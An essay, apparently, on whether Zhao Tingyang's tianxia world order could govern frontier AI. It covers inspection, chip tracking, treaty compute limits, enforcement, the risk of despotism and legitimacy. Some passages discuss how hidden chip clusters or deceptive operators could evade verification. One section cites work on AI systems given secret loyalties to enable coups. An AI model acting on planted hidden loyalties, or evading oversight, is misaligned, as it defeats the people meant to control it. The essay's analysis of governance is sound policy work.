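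In his 2021 essay, Zhao adds safeguards that bar members from important government posts, require them to make their finances public, and disqualify anyone with unexplained wealth. These rules would catch secret bribes, but they would not exclude people who declare a financial interest. For example, Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, co-founded DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so his income from it has a clear explanation. A stricter rule could bar everyone with a stake in an AI company, but many of the people who best understand the newest models work for the companies that build them.

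Prizes also favour some countries. Most winners of the scientific Nobel Prizes have worked in the United States or Europe, so a committee of laureates would be a poor fit for a system meant to include everyone. National academies could nominate members instead, but in many countries the government funds the academy and influences who runs it. David Ownby, the historian who translated the essay, remarks that one might see the Chinese Communist Party in the role of the knowledge committees, except that the Chinese public certainly does not vote to set the agenda. Zhao wants his committees independent of governments and parties, but a rule against holding government posts would not exclude a loyal party member without such a post.

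Choosing committee members by lottery might help. The political scientist Wang Shaoguang has defended drawing lots for public office, as the Athenians did, because bribery and deception cannot influence a random draw. Zhao rejects this method for choosing leaders because he thinks it would mostly produce mediocre ones. His objection is much weaker when everyone in the draw is already an expert. Drawing the members from a list of several thousand qualified people, and replacing them often, would make it hard for a government or company to pack the committee, although somebody would still have to draw up the list.

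## Enforcement, and the danger of the enforcer

If the institution adopted a rule on frontier AI, a developer might ignore it. Luise Müller raised the general problem in Berlin. According to Zhao and colleagues, she said that Confucian improvement promises good results only if each party can be sure that the others will cooperate, and asked where that assurance would come from. A central power could punish anyone who refused. Altruism might make punishment unnecessary, and she suspected that Zhao was relying on altruism, because his book praises mutual rescue. Or cooperation might begin under central control and later continue without it.

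Zhao answered that stable rules come either from mature customs, which people follow by tacit agreement, or from a strong authority that makes laws. He did not trust political authority, because it can turn into dictatorship. He trusted the public little more, since rulers come from the public and many ordinary people would like to be rulers. He also ruled out altruism as too rare and fragile. He put his hopes in a world constitution based on smart democracy, but admitted that he had no practical strategy.

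A constitution does not by itself make its members do what they agreed to. If stable rules need either custom or authority, Zhao has to choose, and one of his own examples suggests that custom would fail. He told the Berlin audience that customs such as villagers building each other's houses have been disappearing since capitalism took hold in China in the 1990s. AI developers work in the kind of market that eroded those customs. So, in answer to Müller, cooperation on dangerous AI probably needs some power to punish, even if most developers never face punishment.

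The more likely an enforcer is to detect violations, the milder its punishments can be. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from a secret training run and would keep the money even if caught. With a 20% chance of detection, a fine would have to exceed $50 billion to deter the company, but with an 80% chance, it would only have to exceed $12.5 billion. No fine helps after a system has destroyed humanity, however, so inspectors would have to find the most dangerous projects before those projects were finished.

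### Finding the chips

Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, so inspectors have something physical to look for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, base a draft treaty on this fact. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers can make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the halt, potentially for decades, and at first only they would sit on the governing council. The treaty is therefore far from a tianxia system, but a tianxia system would have to do much of the same inspection and enforcement.

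Under the treaty, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, each used four or five times the treaty's limit in training. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, and could do smaller runs without either.

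To enforce this, intelligence agencies and police would first have to locate the chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues suggest using supply records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to gather more computing power than that of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

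A rough calculation shows what a hidden cluster could do. It assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, about half the H100's top speed in low-precision arithmetic:

| Chips in the cluster | Cost of the chips | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 160 | $5 million | 17 hours | 72 days |
| 1,600 | $50 million | 2 hours | 7 days |

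The limit of 16 chips is sensible, because a cluster of that size would need two years to break the ban. But 1,600 chips could break it in a week. They would draw about two megawatts, no more than many factories, so electricity records alone would not expose them. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informers, and would have the most trouble with chips that changed hands before the treaty began.

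### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who know where a data centre is must still find out what it is being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods, drawing partly on interviews with 18 experts. Inspectors would check that operators had declared their work truthfully and that nobody was doing undeclared work.

| Method | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
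|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Programs that differ from the declared ones | Suppliers may build in secret weaknesses, and owners may have to replace older chips |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than the operator declared | Cheats might design data and code to fool the check |
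| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false declarations | Everyone who knows may be loyal to the project |
| Interviews with staff | Stories that contradict each other | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence agencies | Secret data centres and cheating at known ones | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues think that each of the six methods, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so using all six would provide a large safety margin. If each method missed half of all violations, and they failed independently, only about 1.6% of violations would escape all six. But the last three methods can all fail together, because a small, loyal team may keep its secret from everyone. These three are also the only methods that states could use soon, since Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the hardware methods until engineers make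 substantial progress on them. In this example, an inspectorate that had to start today might therefore miss nearly half of all violations.

Inspectors could make up for some of this by visiting in person. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that does not exist yet. The draft treaty therefore gives inspectors continuous access to the chips at first. But an inspector who can see a rival's most valuable model may also be able to steal it, so Baker and colleagues want devices that check a company's work without revealing its models, data or code.

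The inspection methods that Baker and colleagues propose also would not cover every project the treaty bans. The methods apply only to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly so that inspectors do not intrude on smaller ones. Two thousand chips running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, sixteen times the treaty's limit. The coalition would have to raise the limit or send inspectors into many more businesses.

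Counting calculations would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. They say they would define such research narrowly. But inspectors cannot detect ideas by measuring a data centre's power use, so they would have to question researchers and encourage their colleagues to report them, which threatens ordinary freedom much more than metering does.

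### Licences, sanctions and refusal

A licence lets an authority examine a project before it becomes dangerous, and the authority can withdraw it as a mild punishment for breaking its conditions. Licensing works only on developers who apply, and it depends on the quality of the tests. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model meets a technical standard does not prove that the standard makes it safe.

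Scher and colleagues propose using economic sanctions, visa bans and limits on chip exports to put pressure on countries that stay outside the treaty. Members would receive protection and access to computing for permitted uses. Sanctions could persuade a country that needs foreign chips, but they would do little against one that already had enough, because they usually take months or years to work and 1,600 chips could finish a forbidden training run in a week.

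If all this failed, the coalition would disrupt the project, because a holdout could soon undo the others' restraint. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in only a couple of years.

The nuclear record suggests that disruption can backfire. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded by expanding his secret weapons programme. A refusal to cooperate with inspectors can also mislead the enforcer. Baker and colleagues note that states could treat such a refusal as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. In 2003 the American government cited Iraq's long record of obstructing inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded, but found no stockpiles. An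 AI enforcer would face the same uncertainty with less time to investigate.

The treaty also provides no way to make the United States or China comply if either cheats. The other could retaliate or resume its own work, but no authority stands above them both. Zhao's institution is supposed to be that authority, but he hasn't specified its inspectors or its armed force. To compel a nuclear power to obey, the institution would need either the help of most other powers or more force than any state has. If it had that much force, it could also compel everyone else.

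### Where companies fit

Companies own many of the chips and employ many of the researchers that an AI inspectorate would have to watch. In Berlin, Neuhäuser objected that companies have no place in Zhao's sequence of world, state and family. He called them almost the opposite of tianxia, because they are built to pursue their own interests in competition with others. He asked how anyone could establish the system against their resistance, and whether they might instead help to bring it about. He also asked who would organise large economic projects if tianxia had no room for companies.

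Zhao called this an especially important question but had done little research on companies and could only guess that a future civilisation would combine elements of capitalism, socialism and other systems.

This leaves it unclear whether a company counts as one of the parties that must gain under Confucian improvement. If it does, the institution could not close a dangerous project without paying the company more than the project was worth to it. If only people count, the institution could close the project as long as the staff, owners and customers all gained more in safety than they lost. The second reading suits Zhao's purpose better because it does not force the world to pay a company to stop endangering it.

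Companies could also help with enforcement. Chipmakers know who buys from them, and companies that rent out computing power can often tell when a customer runs a very large job. Scher and Thiergart note that the methods for verifying treaties could also help a country regulate its own companies, so governments can use this information before a world institution exists. But companies cannot replace inspectors. Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading AI developers have broken promises to invest in safety and silenced whistleblowers, so employees who report violations need someone outside the company to protect them.

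Strict rules can even benefit the largest companies. A licence that costs $10 million would take 0.1% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $50 million one. The few companies that remained would be easier to inspect than a hundred small ones, but the institution would depend on them for expertise, and they could use that dependence to shape its rules.

### A ruler with no outside

Zhao sees that a powerful institution might be dangerous. In his reply to Neuhäuser, he said he could hear the footsteps of a new despotism that would rule through technology. He said people had expected the internet to become a free and democratic society, but it spread prejudice, rumour and hatred, and left everyone's privacy and freedom open to attack.

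He concluded that the more technology advances, the more the world needs a tianxia system. But he listed the internet, AI, quantum technology and the global currency among the material conditions for such a system. A government that controlled all of these could watch almost everyone and, if the currency were digital, stop anyone from buying food. The institution meant to prevent technological despotism would have the means to impose it. Its powers could also be very wide if, as Zhou expects, it could limit every kind of high-risk behaviour.

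Celikates mentioned that supporters of global democracy often prefer a federation because they share Kant's fear that a single world government would become the worst despotism. Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for accepting some of that risk in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Humanity has not drawn one so far. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb from common materials, for instance, a few murderous people could destroy most cities. Bostrom argues that a world with such a technology would need policing that could stop almost any individual, and global governance that could stop any state. In his extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI raises the alarm if someone starts to build a weapon. He warns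 that such powers could also support a tyranny, and does not conclude that governments should create them now.

Bostrom's argument helps Zhao only if AI is a black ball or could produce one. It also implies that the easier it is to cause the disaster, the more surveillance is needed. When a dangerous model requires thousands of chips, inspectors can concentrate on data centres. But if the computing needed keeps falling, a couple of chips may one day do what 1,600 do now. The inspectorate would then have to let the danger spread or start searching homes, without anyone having voted to give it wider powers.

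In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian states weakened largely because later leaders did not share the founders' convictions, and because freer countries showed that people could live better. Surveillance and longer lives for rulers could help a regime survive a change of leader, and a world government would have no freer neighbours. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if only one remained.

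These numbers are guesses, but the difference between them reflects a reasonable fear. In 1989 thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary, which helped bring down their government. Under a world despotism, they would have had nowhere to go. The free movement between regions that Pfannkuche suggested would only help people escape bad local laws. Zhao would keep the existing states, which seems to put tianxia in Caplan's safer case, but it belongs there only if those states could still refuse an order from the world level.

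Tyrants have also needed people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and clerks can deliberately lose files. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this restraint by doing these people's work. They worry that leaders might deploy AI systems loyal only to them, that someone might plant secret loyalties in systems that appear neutral, and that a few people might get exclusive access to the most powerful systems. An AI inspectorate could create all three dangers. If it banned advanced AI for everyone else but kept its own, it would have exclusive access by law. If one government, whether Chinese or American, captured the inspectorate, it could use that advantage against the rest of the world.

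Zhao's own view of morality makes the problem worse. Stefan Gosepath, a philosopher at the Free University, objected that a party strong enough to dominate the others for a long time has good reason to keep doing so and to hide it behind an attractive ideology. Zhao agreed and added, following Nietzsche, that morality exists only where everyone is weak, and thanked God that all humans are. If that is true, nobody can rely on the morality of an enforcer that no one can resist.

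### Dispersing power instead

Zhao Dingxin (2026), a sociologist at Zhejiang University and a different person from Zhao Tingyang, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about power in *智人性与加速问题* ("Sapiensity and the problem of acceleration"). He argues that humans are by nature small-group animals now living in enormous societies, which need coercion and shared beliefs to stop people from enjoying public benefits without contributing. But once rulers have the means of coercion, they tend to use them for their own small group. The staff of a world inspectorate would have the same nature, so its founders' good intentions would not prevent this for long.

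Zhao Dingxin also thinks the familiar restraints on power have failed too often. People with power exploit gaps in the law, and elections work only if the losers accept defeat and the winners leave the rules alone. He therefore wants to reduce the concentration of power itself. Most people would live in loosely connected communities of a few hundred thousand to a few million, armies would become little more than police forces, and AI would do most of the work. Global governance would grow stronger but supply only a few essential public goods.

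Zhao Dingxin does not say whether controlling dangerous AI would be one of them, but his plan would probably fail without it. The world's roughly eight billion people would form about 8,000 communities of a million each. Each might be too weak to conquer its neighbours, but one could still train a dangerous model or release a virus. Somebody would also have to stop successful communities from growing too strong, and a body able to do that everywhere would itself hold concentrated power. Since AI would do most of the work, whoever controlled it might rule in practice. Zhao admits that the world is very unlikely to achieve his plan in full, and offers it mainly as a direction.

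Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a more practical alternative in *分布式AI治理* ("Distributed AI governance", 2025). Jiang argues that governments and international bodies agree easily on principles but struggle to act on them. Organisations published at least 200 sets of ethical guidelines for AI between 2016 and mid-2022. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and ChatGPT appeared in the meantime. Jiang thinks regulators will always lag behind, because developers know more about how people use AI and have stronger incentives to move quickly.

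Jiang would rely instead on many overlapping groups of companies, engineers and users, each with rules that its members accept. Software would help them check that others follow those rules. Companies would comply to protect their reputations and avoid losing customers. Her best example is Tencent's AI assistant Yuanbao. In early 2025 its new terms gave the company permanent rights over whatever users uploaded. Users protested, and Tencent revised the terms three times by 5 March and apologised. According to Jiang, the government said nothing throughout.

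This approach works well in cases like Tencent's, where the terms were public, users could leave, and the company could undo the harm. None of these conditions would hold if a company secretly trained a dangerous model for an army. Jiang also cites the safety policies of leading developers, who promised not to release very dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But competition can weaken voluntary promises when they matter most. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

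Jiang accepts that distributed governance cannot impose severe penalties, and cannot handle military or national questions by itself. She wants public authorities to punish seriously harmful uses of AI, set stricter rules for armed forces and finance, and make companies disclose how their systems work. Her design works well for most uses of AI and would leave a world institution with much less to do, but it does not replace an enforcer for the rare projects that could do irreversible harm everywhere.

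### The safeguards tianxia theory supplies

Zhao told Neuhäuser that the tianxia system must respect everyone's rights and leave room for every culture to develop. But because offenders forfeit rights under his theory of rights on credit, an oppressive institution could accuse its critics of endangering humanity and take away their freedom. Confucian improvement would forbid this if anyone applied it honestly, since the critics would be worse off, but the theory does not say who would apply it when the institution was the offender. The experts' veto doesn't help, because officials can abuse their power without first submitting a proposal.

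The balance of force in the Zhou system is a more useful safeguard. The centre was stronger than any one member, but two large states together could match its six divisions and three could outnumber them. A modern version might limit the institution's computing power as well as its weapons. But states strong enough together to resist a tyrant could also protect a forbidden AI project. Zhao recounts that the first Qin emperor wanted to restore tianxia until his minister Li Si persuaded him that a centralised state would give him more real power and prevent wars between the lords. The leaders of a world institution that kept failing to enforce its rules would face the same argument for centralising power.

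The most practical protections come from outside tianxia theory, though they would suit a network with no single centre. Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors look only at large-scale computing. If the inspection devices can also shut chips down, they recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. Separate bodies could inspect, judge and punish, much as nuclear inspectors report violations but leave sanctions to the Security Council. The strongest powers could also expire unless the member states renewed them. Without an end date, even a 0.5% yearly chance that someone would seize the institution compounds to about 39% over a century.

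Suppose five regions each held a key and any three could authorise a shutdown. If each region had a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing to one, and the regions decided independently, the chance of an abusive shutdown would be less than 1%. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance of them blocking a necessary shutdown would be equally small. A single keyholder would make each mistake 10% of the time. But if one government controlled three of the regions, it would control the institution.

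## What would make its authority legitimate

Dividing the shutdown keys among five regions would make the institution harder to abuse but would not give it the right to tell anyone what to do. An authority has that right, or legitimacy, if people have some reason to obey it besides fear of punishment. For Zhao, this reason is *minxin*, the people's hearts. He told Sun Xiangchen in Berlin that the strong states of the late Zhou period failed to become masters of tianxia because they lacked the great virtue that wins people's hearts. By virtue he meant services to civilisation more than personal goodness, such as those of the legendary sages who taught people to use fire, farm and build houses. A world institution for AI would have a harder time winning hearts this way, because its greatest service would be to prevent a disaster that people would then never see.

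### Needs and wants

Zhao admits that nobody has defined minxin clearly, and regrets having compared it to Rousseau's general will. He roughly defines it as what meets everyone's needs and therefore wins general acceptance. He distinguishes this from what people want. A teacher, he says, tries to pass on good knowledge, but that may not be what the students want to learn. The world has far fewer good things than people want, so he thinks following the majority's desires would eventually exhaust it. When Hanafi defended social movements, Zhao answered that they sometimes ask for more than the world can provide, and quoted an old saying that a housewife knows what it costs to run a family.

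Survival is the clearest need, so minxin should easily justify preventing an uncontrollable AI. But people with incurable diseases also need cures, and AI might help find them. Zhao's distinction between needs and wants can rule out the wish for a more entertaining chatbot, but it does not resolve conflicts between needs.

### From everyone's consent to reason

Zhao thinks a constitution should be a contract between the government and everyone, and among all the people. No existing constitution meets this standard, because none has had everyone's consent, and Zhao considers 100% agreement almost impossible. He does not trust majority agreement as a substitute, since powerful groups can manipulate majorities. He also told Hanafi that democracy is a way to distribute rights and power, not a definition of what is good. He concludes that the system closest to universal agreement is one chosen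 through reason, which he expects to lead to an order that benefits everyone.

Zhao told Luise Müller that people who are aware of their existence want to go on existing, and that they can exist only with others. He argued that rational people would therefore put mutual safety first and adopt the rule of Confucian improvement, by which anyone gains only if everyone does. He called this argument purely theoretical and said it does not determine any practical strategy. Even as theory, it assumes too much about how people weigh risks. A patient with a year to live might rationally accept a small risk to humanity in return for faster medical research.

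No one has actually agreed to the decisions reached by reason, either. The American philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. Zhao complains that Rawls seems to have assumed the people choosing were already liberals. A critic could equally suspect Zhao of assuming that rational people already share his views.

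The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority offers a better defence of Zhao's proposal, because it does not depend on imaginary consent. In Raz's view, an authority is normally legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement. Developers have reason not to destroy humanity, so an institution that understood the dangers better than they did could have authority over them, but only on matters it understood better. This defence would also have to answer David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, who points out that being right does not give someone authority over others.

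### The charge of circularity

Pfannkuche argued that Zhao's account of legitimacy ends up where it started. As Zhao and colleagues record, he set out the steps as follows:

1. A system of rules is legitimate if everyone agrees to it.
2. Since that is impossible, it is legitimate if most people agree to it.
3. Since a majority may not choose what is best for people, it is legitimate only if it expresses minxin.

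But minxin means rules that are good for everyone and that everyone therefore accepts, so the third step requires the universal agreement that Zhao had already called impossible.

Zhao admitted that his argument is circular. He said he used to fear circular arguments but now doubts that any philosophy can avoid them, because life does not follow the laws of logic. He added that even the basic concepts of David Hilbert's geometry reportedly define one another. Hilbert's axioms do fix the meanings of "point" and "line" together, but they do not prove that physical space has this geometry, which physicists had to test by measurement. Similarly, Zhao can define legitimacy and minxin in terms of each other, but he still needs separate evidence that a particular institution has either.

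Zhao could avoid the circularity by defining minxin as what people *would* accept if they judged by their needs. Minxin would then differ from actual agreement, but somebody would have to decide what people need. He therefore has to choose between a standard that no institution can meet and one that experts could declare their own institution had met.

Pfannkuche concluded that people must usually settle for majority support, and that everyone should be able to take part in deliberation before a vote. The regional laws he suggested would keep minorities from losing every time, but they would not suit a limit on frontier AI training, because a region with an exemption could endanger all the others. A minority that opposed the limit would have to obey it, so its chance to be heard before the vote is more important.

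### When people disagree about what is good

Celikates asked how legitimacy relates to moral rightness. If an institution is legitimate because its decisions are right, it needs no particular procedure, and tianxia becomes a moral ideal rather than a political one. He also argued that people who disagree deeply cannot settle their conflicts by appealing to a common good defined in advance, since they may disagree about that definition too.

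Zhao agreed that ethics cannot establish political legitimacy. He stressed instead that a tianxia system would be politically rational, because it would bring peace, stability, a world-scale economy and efficient technology. He called its ethical value a by-product. These are good reasons to want such an institution, but a conqueror could promise the same things, and few people would think such a promise gave him the right to rule.

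Zhao also told Gosepath that rational discussion can clear up small misunderstandings but not serious conflicts, which come from a gulf between people's hearts rather than their minds. If so, a rational decision by experts won't close that gulf either. Religion is an obvious source of such conflicts. In an article described on TELOSscope, the Telos Press blog, William Xing examines how Zhao and two other theorists treat religion. Xing suggests that if tianxia thinking were especially good at managing diversity, it would have to be particularly sensitive to religious diversity. Some believers might think that creating an artificial mind usurps God's role, while others consider it a duty to heal the sick by any available means. They could accept the same estimate of the danger from AI and still disagree about whether to build it.

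### Equal standing and prepaid rights

Neuhäuser asked which values everyone could accept in their hearts as well as by reason. He suggested human rights as a candidate and asked what procedure could turn them into minxin. He also asked whether a tianxia system would recognise everyone's equal moral standing, and which rights this would include. He said people now compare themselves online with others all over the world, so respect within a family or nation no longer satisfies them.

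Zhao answered with his theory of "prepaid human rights", or rights on credit. He thinks duties are the logical basis of rights, because a duty entails a right but not the reverse. Many legal theorists would disagree, since on the usual view one person's right not to be killed is the same thing as everyone else's duty not to kill that person, and neither is the basis of the other.

The rule that offenders lose the matching right also gives strange results. Applied literally, it would take away a murderer's right to life, yet Zhao supports abolishing the death penalty, so he must think some protection survives even the worst crime. It is unclear which right matches the offence of training a dangerous AI model, which puts everyone's life at risk. Losing access to large computers would be a reasonable penalty, but losing the right to life or a fair trial would not.

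Zhao did not say whether rights or cultures take priority when the two conflict, although Neuhäuser had mentioned sexism as a practice that people confuse with cultural diversity. A world ballot on AI would force the institution to decide. Zarrow notes that smart democracy requires universal suffrage, so the institution would have to insist that women could vote everywhere. It would also have to persuade governments that do not hold free elections to allow a free vote on AI. A state might well see this as a bigger intrusion than the limit on training.

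### Hierarchy and unequal gains

Gosepath objected to the hierarchy in Confucian ethics, which assumes that a father knows what is best for his family and a ruler what is best for the people. He argued that people who know too little cannot tell whether their ruler is good, and asked why those who know enough to tell should obey him. Zhao called hierarchy a serious problem and said removing it was one of his aims in rebuilding tianxia. But under his proposal, experts can still overrule the public because they know better, much as his teacher knows better than the students.

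A world institution for AI would be much harder to judge by its results than a doctor is. People without medical training can notice when a doctor's patients keep dying, but a ban that had prevented a catastrophe would look the same as one that had never been necessary. To deserve trust, the institution would therefore have to publish its evidence and let independent critics test it, except for details that would help someone build a dangerous system.

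Gosepath also saw that one party could dominate the others even while they all gained a little. Suppose that two blocs of countries each start with an income of 100. One grows by 10% a year and the other by 1%, so every year passes the test of Confucian improvement. After 50 years the first bloc has an income of about 11,700 and the second has 164, so the first could dictate terms to the second. Pfannkuche made a similar point about the weaker Pareto standard, that even slavery allows Pareto improvements.

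Zhao replied that complete equality, which he does not promise, might cause the "heat death" of civilisation. That is a fair answer to a demand for equal incomes, but it does not address domination. A limit on AI could leave two countries with the only advanced systems and give everyone else slightly cheaper medicine. Everyone would gain, but most of the world would depend on those two countries. The institution would need a separate rule about power, such as a guarantee that no country could cut off another's access.

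### Included without a say

The history of tianxia gives some reason to worry about this kind of dependence. *Whither Chinese IR*, an article on Chinese theories of international relations, quotes the scholar Hun Joon Kim, who argues that "voluntary submission" to the old order looks like a myth from its edges, and that the submission resulted from structural power. Zarrow observes that Koreans and Vietnamese hardly saw themselves as insiders, and doubts that the Dzungars, an Inner Asian people conquered by the Qing dynasty, ever accepted the dynasty's claim to represent tianxia. He concludes that tianxia excluded people as much as it included them.

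In *Tianxia and Its Discontents*, Joyce C. H. Liu (2026) describes tianxia as a colonial form of power that hides domination behind "the language of moral inclusion". She sees this pattern continuing in an emerging "Digital Tianxia", an empire of data systems and predictive software that depends on extraction and on control through confinement. In her view, it parallels Western imperialism rather than countering it, and the two are increasingly entangled.

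Zhao rejects the old hierarchy, so Liu's criticism does not prove that an institution designed on Zhao's principles would have to be colonial. But it shows why the principle that nobody is outside cannot establish legitimacy by itself. A refugee whose face is in a border database is inside a digital system but has no say in how officials use it. People who label data for AI companies or live near data centres could likewise be included in the world institution without having a say in what it does. For their inclusion to mean much, they would need to be able to challenge its decisions and sometimes win.

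### Compensating late developers

Countries still building an AI industry have a particular reason to object to a limit on frontier training, because the leaders would keep their existing models while late developers would lose their chance to catch up. In a June survey of American adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), 51% said that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% said that it would narrow it.

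An invented example shows when compensation could solve the problem. Suppose that each group of countries values its future at 100 units, and that the limit reduces the chance of losing that future by four percentage points. Each group then gains four units of safety. Late developers had a 10% chance of building an industry worth 50 units, so giving up that chance costs them five. They need more than one unit of compensation to come out ahead, and here they receive 1.5:

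| Group | Gain in safety | Cost of the limit | Without compensation | If countries without an industry pay | If leaders pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | +4 | −2 | +2 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Late developers | +4 | −5 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Countries without an AI industry | +4 | −1 | +3 | +1.5 | +3 |

The limit passes Zhao's test of Confucian improvement only with compensation, but it then passes no matter who pays, even if some of the world's poorest countries have to pay richer ones to stop. The test does not require the leading countries to pay, though most people would think they should, since they created most of the danger and keep their head start.

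Compensation also cannot work if the limit reduces the danger too little. The limit costs the three groups eight units in total, so it must lower the chance of catastrophe by more than about 2.7 percentage points for the gains to exceed the costs. A government that thinks the reduction is one point will see the limit as a loss for the world, and by that estimate no way of dividing the costs will make the limit pass the test.

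Earlier agreements suggest what late developers might ask for. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A similar delay would undermine an AI limit, because a late developer could use the extra years to build the system the limit was meant to prevent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries without the bomb, and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Those powers still have their weapons, and many other members resent that. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but by the OECD's count they did not reach that amount until 2022.

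Late developers would therefore be wise to ask for compensation in advance. Money would help, but it would not replace the independence of having their own industry. Guaranteed access to computing for permitted uses would come closer, especially if the computers were on their own territory, where a rival could not easily switch them off.

Zhao's definition of Confucian improvement covers every person, not just every country, and no payment could compensate everyone for a limit on AI. A patient with a year to live, for example, may die before slower research finds a cure. Applied this strictly, the test would block almost any limit on AI and almost any large decision to allow it. To make the test usable, Zhao would have to apply it to groups, or to people's prospects before they know who will fall ill. With either change, some individuals would still be made worse off without their consent.

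### Acting without consent

The best argument for an authority that not everyone has accepted is that the people creating the danger have not asked for consent either. If a company trains a system that might kill everyone, it imposes that risk on about eight billion people. Stopping the company also imposes losses, but they are usually smaller and easier to reverse. Most moral traditions don't require a bystander to get everyone's consent before taking a gun from someone who is firing into a crowd.

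But this only justifies stopping the shooting. It doesn't give the bystander a right to run the shooter's life, or give a world institution that stopped a dangerous project a right to govern the whole AI industry. The argument also depends on how likely the disaster is. Hardly anyone would insist on a vote first if the chance of extinction were 50%, but if it were one in a million, most people would want a say before they gave up the benefits. Since experts disagree widely about the true figure, an institution that could decide for itself when an emergency existed could avoid the need for consent whenever it liked.

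The case for acting without consent also weakens over time. An institution that discovers a dangerous training run cannot consult the world within a day, but after a year or two it can no longer say that it had no time. In 2024 about 640 million Indians voted in a general election that lasted six weeks. A world ballot would be much bigger and harder to organise, but that would not justify decades of emergency rule. Emergency powers with no deadline tend to last. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it repeatedly until November 2017, and then put several of its powers into ordinary law.

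Some campaigners want the opposite arrangement, in which a ban needs no vote to continue. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* quotes a statement whose signatories want governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and there is "strong public buy-in". Governments would thus need the public's approval to lift the ban but not to impose it. This makes sense if superintelligence could be fatal, because people can end a ban later but cannot undo extinction. But the ban could also last for ever without majority support, if public support for building superintelligence never became strong enough to end it.

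A better compromise would be to let the institution halt a project immediately, but only for as long as it takes to hold a vote. If the public then voted to resume dangerous training, Zhao would let the experts overrule it, because survival is a need and the benefits of AI are mostly wants. Someone who bases legitimacy on consent could also oppose the majority, because people may accept a risk of death for themselves but may not impose it on the minority. Neither argument gives the experts a right to continue the halt once the evidence of danger is gone.

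### What opinion polls can show

Opinion polls are the most obvious evidence of what people accept, but most don't measure support for a world authority. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) reports a survey of 36,405 adults in 34 countries. Most wanted nations to work together on common threats, even if this meant compromising on some national interests. This is evidence of support for cooperation in general, but people who support a climate treaty may not want a world institution to control AI.

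Other polls measure concern. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria, Brazil and the United States but not China. Just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. Zhao believes people share fears more widely than desires, so he might take this as a sign of minxin. But they were a minority, and they may have been thinking of jobs rather than extinction.

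Attitudes also vary from place to place. According to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, the polling company Mandate asked nearly 14,000 people in nine countries about AI. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said that its effects on society were already negative, but only 35% in the seven continental European countries did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Ipsos surveys from 30 countries, finds that the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose in many, but not all, of them between 2022 and 2025. If minxin is what everyone accepts, differences this large make it hard for anyone to claim to have found it.

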